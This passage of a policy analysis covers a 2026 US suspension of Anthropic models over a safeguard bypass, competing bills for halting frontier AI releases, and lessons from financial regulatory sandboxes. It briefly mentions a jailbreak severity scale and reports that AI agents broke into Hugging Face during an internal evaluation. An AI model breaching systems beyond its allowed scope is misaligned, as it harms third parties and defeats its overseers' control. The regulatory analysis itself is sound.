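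Besides making the repair, Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The dispute began over one bypass, and the resulting commitments also covered models that did not yet exist. These commitments may be sensible, but the government obtained them while it was keeping the company's best products off the market.

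### Criticism of the suspension

The suspension also harmed security. American cybersecurity professionals lost a tool they were using for defence. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, although some of those employees may have been best able to repair the safeguards.

Many critics objected mainly to the process. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked what would have to happen before the restrictions ended, and who would decide.

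The government's history with Anthropic made these questions harder to avoid. The Pentagon had stopped working with the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the export controls proved that decision right. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's supporters could see the order as part of a campaign to punish the company. Nobody outside the government can tell whether that view is correct, because Commerce had published no standard for judging the order.

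Defenders of the order have a good argument that officials had to take a first step quickly, based on what they knew. Fable 5 was already available around the world, and if the bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed, each day spent on procedure would have given attackers another day with the model. A temporary stop could also be reversed, unlike an attack on a power grid. But the need for a fast first step does not explain why the government took 18 days to finish, or why it could not put its reasons in writing during that time.

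The power to stop a model was the only one of the four features of a testing regime that was present, and it rested on a contested reading of the law. No regulator was supervising a test. Government evaluators had examined the safeguards before launch, but at Anthropic's invitation. No plan set out which findings would justify a halt or what fixes would end it, and the restrictions had no end date.

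A plan could have settled the main disagreement, over how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on the first. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to order a repair and when to order a halt. The regulator should do the scoring itself, since a developer has an interest in a low score.

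### Reviews since June

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but OpenAI was following its outline by 26 June. The company showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before it began the limited release that officials had requested. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

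OpenAI was free to refuse, but Anthropic's models were still under restriction that day, so refusing must have looked risky. The June case probably made voluntary review more effective by showing what the government might do to a company that did not cooperate. It also made the review less predictable, because developers could not tell which requests they could safely decline.

Anthropic has promised more than the order calls for. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and supply computing power for tests. These promises could cover biology as well as hacking, which would fill the largest gap in the order.

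Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. The benchmark is classified, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. A company might change a model after a review, or release it unchanged after officials raised concerns, without outsiders hearing of it.

### Five proposals for a legal power

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several proposals would create a legal basis for stopping a model, but none had become law by late November 2026. The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft are known only from secondhand accounts, so some entries in the table are uncertain.

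| Proposal | Trigger and proof | Who decides | What stops, and for how long | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Apparently an imminent catastrophe; standard of proof unclear | Probably the Commerce Department | Unclear | Unclear | Introduced July 2026; sent to committee |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A model judged unsafe; standard of proof unclear | The government; its exact powers still under discussion in September | Release; duration unclear | Federal court | No published text in September |
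| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent danger: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use; duration unclear | Presumably a federal appeals court | Pitched to lawmakers by October |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | An incident outside structured testing; standard of proof unclear | Department of Homeland Security | A system in operation, which may have to slow down or shut down; duration unclear | Unclear | Introduced, not passed |
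| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Failure to take part in federal evaluation; no proof of danger needed | The ban is in the bill; the Energy Department runs the evaluations | Release, until the developer complies | Ordinary courts | Introduced September 2025, not passed |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and its cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The federal government would license private verification organisations to do the checking and could revoke their licences for poor work.

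Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the discussion draft from which the bill grew required an audit every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft also gave CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its current annual budget. The money might matter more than any single legal power, because CAISI could use it to hire people able to judge the evidence. However, a developer could launch a model the week after one audit and replace it before the next, so the audits would not serve as a test before release.

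Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted government experts involved.

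CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's draft bill, under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the kind the bill lists would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators who want to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

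Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives Homeland Security a shutdown power.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

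This is the only one of the five that clearly requires developers to take part in a government test before release, though they would not have to pass it. A company that cooperated fully could release its model after a terrible result, and the department would have to rely on other laws or ask Congress for more power. The bill requires the department to propose a permanent system of oversight within about a year, so its sponsors may see the first programme as a way to gather evidence for stronger rules. Like the EU's fines, the bill's minimum penalty may be too low to deter the largest companies by itself.

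### An agency or a court

An agency can act quickly and employ people who understand the technology. But it also answers to the president, who may favor some developers and be hostile to others. In an essay published days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A judge who cannot easily be removed offers some of that protection, and would have made Commerce explain why it had singled out Fable 5.

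Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side first. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. The earlier reporting step in Anthropic's procedure is slower, because evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report a danger. In June, about that much time passed between the launch of Fable 5 and the order to stop it. A law should require evaluators to report an imminent danger as soon as they find it.

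Lack of technical expertise is a better objection to relying on a judge, who would probably defer to Commerce's experts or be swayed by whichever side explained itself better. Classified evidence makes this worse, because the developer may have to answer it without being allowed to see it.

The two approaches could work together. Commerce might stop a model by its own order for five days, and the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. In the June case, the government would have had to show its evidence to a judge by 17 June. If the evidence had persuaded the judge, the models would have stayed off, with far less suspicion about the government's motive. Otherwise, customers would have had them back two weeks earlier.

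### How much danger, and how soon

The figures in Anthropic's draft, $1 billion and 50 people, nearly match those in the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act. They are reasonable for a power that would disrupt so many customers. On the public evidence, Commerce could not have met this standard in June. People who think the suspension was an overreaction will count that in the draft's favour, but those who believe Sacks will see it as a serious defect.

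The word "imminent" is more of a problem than the figures. Suppose a model gives a small group reliable help with a biological weapon, and the group needs a year to build one. The danger is foreseeable when the company releases the model, but a strict judge might find that it is not yet imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, stopping the model would achieve little. A better test would be whether the release is imminent and the harm is foreseeable.

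Fathom (2026), a non-profit, supports the FRONTIER Act but has a similar complaint about it, and wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their protection early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Developers can object that early powers could lead to interventions like the one in June, when officials acted on a single disputed report. That risk is smaller if the early power is only to order repairs, because repairs cost a developer little and the order could be based on a demonstrated bypass. Most of the debate in Washington has been about the shutdown, although a regulator would probably order repairs far more often.

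### Federal law and state law

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on transparency and reporting. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of the three appears to make release conditional on a regulator's test.

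Both the June discussion draft and Anthropic's draft would override some of these laws. The discussion draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use AI. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They had reason to expect some support in Congress, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from another bill.

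Supporters of a single national law point out that a developer releases the same model in every state. If several states required their own tests before release, the strictest or slowest state would in effect decide for the whole country. The federal government also has the classified information needed to judge some cyber and weapons risks. Opponents reply that states have passed laws while Congress has not, and that a weak federal law would prevent states from passing stronger ones. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its draft is consistent with that statement only if the draft counts as strong.

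The case for overriding state law therefore depends on what replaces it. Under the June draft, the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years along with the limits on the states, unless Congress renewed them. Companies might then face no federal or state rules until the states passed new laws.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

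## Which lessons from finance hold for frontier models

Financial sandboxes are the main precedent for supervised tests of AI, but finance took the idea from medicine. Ahern credits it to Sir Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who used drug trials as his model in 2015. The FCA kept the trial's plan, small number of participants and end date, but it let firms choose whether to enter, whereas anyone who wants to sell a new medicine has to run trials.

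The case for doing the same with frontier models is an argument by analogy:

- Premise 1: Financial sandboxes let regulators learn about new products, and let firms launch them, without serious reported harm.
- Premise 2: They did so because of identifiable design features.
- Premise 3: Regulators can reproduce those features for frontier models.
- Conclusion: A similar arrangement should work for frontier models.

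### Who makes the argument, and about which products

Many governments already act on some version of this argument. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counted 31 national sandboxes for AI innovation, some still in preparation. In *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes*, Plato-Shinar and Godwin say the spread of AI has made sandboxes necessary, and look to fintech for lessons on how regulators can work together. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, Nabil (2024) thinks the case for sandboxes is perhaps stronger for AI than it was for fintech, because so many countries are still deciding how to regulate AI.

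These papers are mostly about ordinary AI products. Nabil's examples include exam-grading software, language teaching with virtual reality, and AI in medicine. He warns that there is no single AI industry, so a general sandbox needs specialised ones beside it. This is good advice for exam software, but a regulator that can test such software safely may still be unable to test a model that can take over a company's network.

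Allen rejects the analogy for generative AI. She argues that the technology brings the public too little benefit to justify relaxing the rules that protect people. She cites a Stanford study in which specialised legal research tools gave false answers more than 17% of the time, and in one case more than 34%. Her evidence dates from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. If they are now more useful, her objection about benefits is weaker, but the improvement also makes them more dangerous.

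Allen objects mainly to the regulatory relief that sandboxes give firms, and a frontier test need not offer any. She borrows a distinction between "accommodation" of a new technology and "taming" it from Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Taming means making the technology meet regulatory standards even if that slows innovation, and Allen prefers it. A compulsory test with a power to halt would be a form of taming, and much of her case against sandboxes therefore does not apply to it.

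Two other criticisms apply more directly to frontier models. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026), a fact sheet from the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that a sandbox will not contain the largest technology companies and will give them a convenient way around the law. The Regulatory Review reports the complaint that financial sandboxes create an appearance of legitimacy without dealing with systemic risk, meaning harm that spreads well beyond one firm and its customers.

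### Did financial sandboxes avoid serious harm?

Financial sandboxes seem to have helped firms launch. Nabil reports the British government's claim that the FCA's sandbox got firms to market about 40% faster. The evidence on harm is much thinner, because the FCA's report on the first year gave no figures for customers' losses or complaints. Allen concludes that after ten years there is little or no hard evidence that sandboxes have improved public welfare.

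Supporters can reply that people would have noticed if a test had ruined its customers, which is probably true, but the tests were too small to do much damage. Under Australia's exemption, for example, 100 retail customers with at most A$10,000 each at stake could lose no more than A$1 million in total. The absence of serious losses in such tests is good evidence that caps work, but it does little to show that a supervisor can recognise a serious danger in time.

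There have also been too few tests to rule out rare disasters. Nabil counts 150 firms in the FCA's sandbox by November 2021. Even if all 150 had run tests without causing serious harm, the rate of serious harm could be as high as about 2% per test (at 95% confidence). That risk is tolerable if the worst outcome is that some customers lose money and the firm repays them, but it would be far too high for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

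### Did the design produce the results?

American states copied the design with much less success. At least eleven set up sandboxes for finance or other fields. Nabil reports that by November 2021 only three states' fintech sandboxes had admitted any participants, while Hong Kong's had admitted 223.

Divided authority is a likely reason. Nabil cites Allen's example of a firm offering automated financial advice, which could fall under two federal agencies, and under several more if it also offered banking. No single agency could give the firm much relief, and a state cannot waive federal law. The FCA, by contrast, could authorise most of its participants itself.

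Frontier models also lack a regulator with authority over the whole product, though a defender of the analogy can fairly answer that this is one more feature to copy from finance. In the European Union, the authority running a sandbox supervises the product, while the Commission enforces the duties on the underlying model. In the United States, no regulator has statutory authority over either the product or the model as such.

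### Caps, refunds and reversible effects

Capping the number of customers, as in finance, works for frontier models only with changes. In finance the customer is usually the person at risk, so fewer customers means less harm, but the user of a frontier model may be the source of the danger. If 100 people try out an office assistant, the cap limits lost files and misdirected emails quite well. It gives little protection if one of the 100 wants to build a biological weapon. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation, with no customers involved. A regulator therefore has to limit who uses the model and what it can do, as well as how many people use it.

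Compensation also needs changes, and it fails for the largest harms. Refunds worked in the FCA's tests because the loss was money, the victim was a customer, and the firm could pay. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that evaluation. A stranger whose data an agent steals may never find out which model did it, and compensation cannot reverse a death. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act determines "who bears technological uncertainty". In the FCA's tests the firm bore much of it, through guarantees and extra capital, but in a frontier test most of it could fall on people who never agreed to take part.

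A large bank's collapse hurts people who never had an account there, but the start-ups in financial sandboxes were too small to cause such a collapse. Regulators prevent bank failures with other tools, such as capital requirements and continuous supervision, so the sandbox record provides no evidence about whether a sandbox could prevent them.

Tests of a frontier model are partly reversible if the model stays on its developer's servers, but not if the developer has published the weights. A financial firm that ends a test can close the accounts and return the money. A developer can cut off access to its own servers, but it cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied from the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, it cannot cut off access either. Some payments are also irreversible, and the FCA dealt with this by making firms guarantee the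 funds. A guarantee works for payments because a firm can replace lost money, but paying money would not make a dangerous model private again.

### Why firms enter and obey

The licence requirement that brought firms into the FCA's sandbox has no equivalent for general-purpose models, so this feature fails under present law.

The other attractions are weaker too. Fintech start-ups needed help with rules written before their products existed, whereas Ahern notes that the EU wrote the AI Act specifically for AI. Start-ups also wanted credibility to help them raise money. Frontier developers need it less. Allen cites $3.9 billion of venture capital for generative AI start-ups in the third quarter of 2024, not counting the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised. She also reports the view of the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy that loosening rules makes most sense in staid industries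 with little innovation, which does not describe AI.

There is some evidence that leading developers will join a programme called a sandbox without being legally required to. Nabil reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined one that Singapore opened in 2023 for evaluating generative AI. But he describes it as narrower than the others he studied, and joining an evaluation programme presumably commits a company to much less than joining a test that a regulator can halt.

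The balance of power between small firms and a strong regulator is also hard to reproduce. A start-up with one product and no licence has a strong incentive to obey its case officer. Frontier developers are among the richest companies in the world, which is why Public Citizen expects a sandbox to fail with them. Barclays and NatWest, which are also large, did take part in the FCA's sandbox, but the FCA already supervised them and they needed its permission for much of their business. The regulator had power over firms because they depended on it, and a law could make large AI developers depend on one too. This feature therefore holds with changes, if the regulator controls something the developer needs, such as permission to release its next model.

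### Staff who understand the product

Expert staff are easier to reproduce, but they are expensive. The FCA had people who understood payments and lending before the first start-up applied. Allen thinks officials who lack technical knowledge are more likely to adopt a company's point of view. She also cites Ford's observation that collaboration with industry can turn into deregulation when the regulator lacks expertise in the subject.

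Regulators of ordinary AI products often lack expertise in the fields where the products are used. Nabil notes that supervising a medical system requires knowledge of health law, which a general AI regulator is unlikely to have. Frontier models present a different problem, because risks such as help with cyberattacks or deception by an agent can arise in any field. Their regulator needs specialists in the models themselves, computer security and biology. Few companies train frontier models, so one well-funded team could cover them all. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build such a team.

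Dividing the work among many regulators would be harder. Allen reports that when financial regulators tried cross-border tests, coordinating 23 authorities placed a heavy burden on the lead regulators.

Even a very good team would know less about its subject than the FCA's case officers did. A payments expert can follow a transfer from one account to another and explain every step. Not even the people who trained a frontier model can yet explain its behaviour that completely. The lesson about expertise therefore holds with changes, and expertise should reassure the public less than it did in finance.

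### A planned exit

An exit plan works for a frontier product as long as the developer controls access to the product and few people depend on it. Deciding what the product moves on to after testing is harder. A firm leaving the FCA's sandbox could apply for full authorisation, with permanent rules and supervision.

Allen, drawing on Sarro's research, reports that crypto platforms in Canada still could not comply with the ordinary law when their test terms expired. Regulators had to choose between enforcing that law, which would in practice have shut the platforms down, and making the exemptions permanent. They chose permanent exemptions. Allen thinks this was predictable, because a business with many employees and customers is hard to rein in.

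A frontier developer may have millions of customers before the test begins, and a refusal at the end would disappoint those who expect its next model. The United States also has no federal regime that would cover the model after the test, so the end of supervised testing would largely end federal supervision. The lesson of planned exit therefore holds with changes, but the law has to provide duties that continue after release, such as monitoring and incident reports.

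### What to change

Some features of the financial sandbox carry over to frontier models and others need a substitute, so a frontier regime should differ from it in at least four ways. Parts of each change are already in law or have been proposed by a named source, and the rest is inferred from the comparison with finance.

| Change | What it replaces | Already proposed or in law | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
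| Staged access | A cap on customers | The US executive order of June 2026 provides for trusted partners to get a model before wider release | A regulator must agree to each stage, including some internal use |
| Insurance or a bond | Refunds from the firm | Participants in EU sandboxes stay liable for damage to third parties, as The Regulatory Review reports | Compulsory insurance for frontier tests, and a bond that the developer forfeits if it breaks the terms |
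| Compulsory entry above a threshold | An existing licence requirement | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires evaluation of models above a computing threshold | A supervised test with a power to halt |
| Published reasons | Terms settled privately | The Datasphere Initiative wants clear public reporting of outcomes | Reasons for each admission and suspension |

With staged access, each stage would set who may use the model, which tools it has and what it may do without approval. The first stage should cover the developer's own use of its most capable agents, since an agent can attack other people's computers before it is released. Publishing the weights should be a separate, final stage, because it is the only stage the regulator cannot undo. Developers will object to the delay at each stage, which the regulator can reduce by deciding in advance what evidence each stage requires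 and by letting a minor update start at the stage its predecessor had reached.

Insurance pays people who suffer a loss, including people who never used the product, and gives the insurer a reason to check the developer's precautions. A bond is money that the developer deposits before the test and loses if it hides an incident or ignores an order to stop. If the bond is $500 million and the developer could have earned 5% a year on the money elsewhere, a six-month test costs a developer that keeps to the terms about $12.5 million, while one that breaks them loses the whole $500 million. The regulator only has to prove the breach, not that a particular model caused an injury. The bond would have to grow with the size of the company, because a fixed amount could be too small to deter the richest developers and too large for small ones to afford. Neither a bond nor insurance could pay for a catastrophe,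 so both should supplement the power to halt a test.

Compulsory entry would give the regulator power over developers like the power the FCA already had over firms through licensing. Compulsion may make developers less candid, and it should apply only to the most capable models. The financial precedent fits hiring tools and exam software much more closely, and voluntary sandboxes run by specialised regulators, as Nabil recommends, remain a sensible choice for them.

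Published reasons would help people outside the test judge whether the regulator is favouring a company. Allen points out that the people a sandbox product affects may be unable to learn the terms, let alone object to them. The Datasphere Initiative adds that civil society and academics are often missing from AI sandboxes. Where entry is compulsory, the regulator would publish its reasons for finding that a model is above the threshold and for letting it move to the next stage.

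Publishing the reasons for a suspension needs more care, because attackers could use a full account of a safeguard's weakness to exploit it. Within a few days, the regulator could publish the legal ground, the general type of danger and the conditions for restarting, but hold back the technical details until the developer has fixed the fault. If the fault can't be fixed, the details should stay secret, and an independent reviewer with access to them should confirm that the published reasons are accurate.
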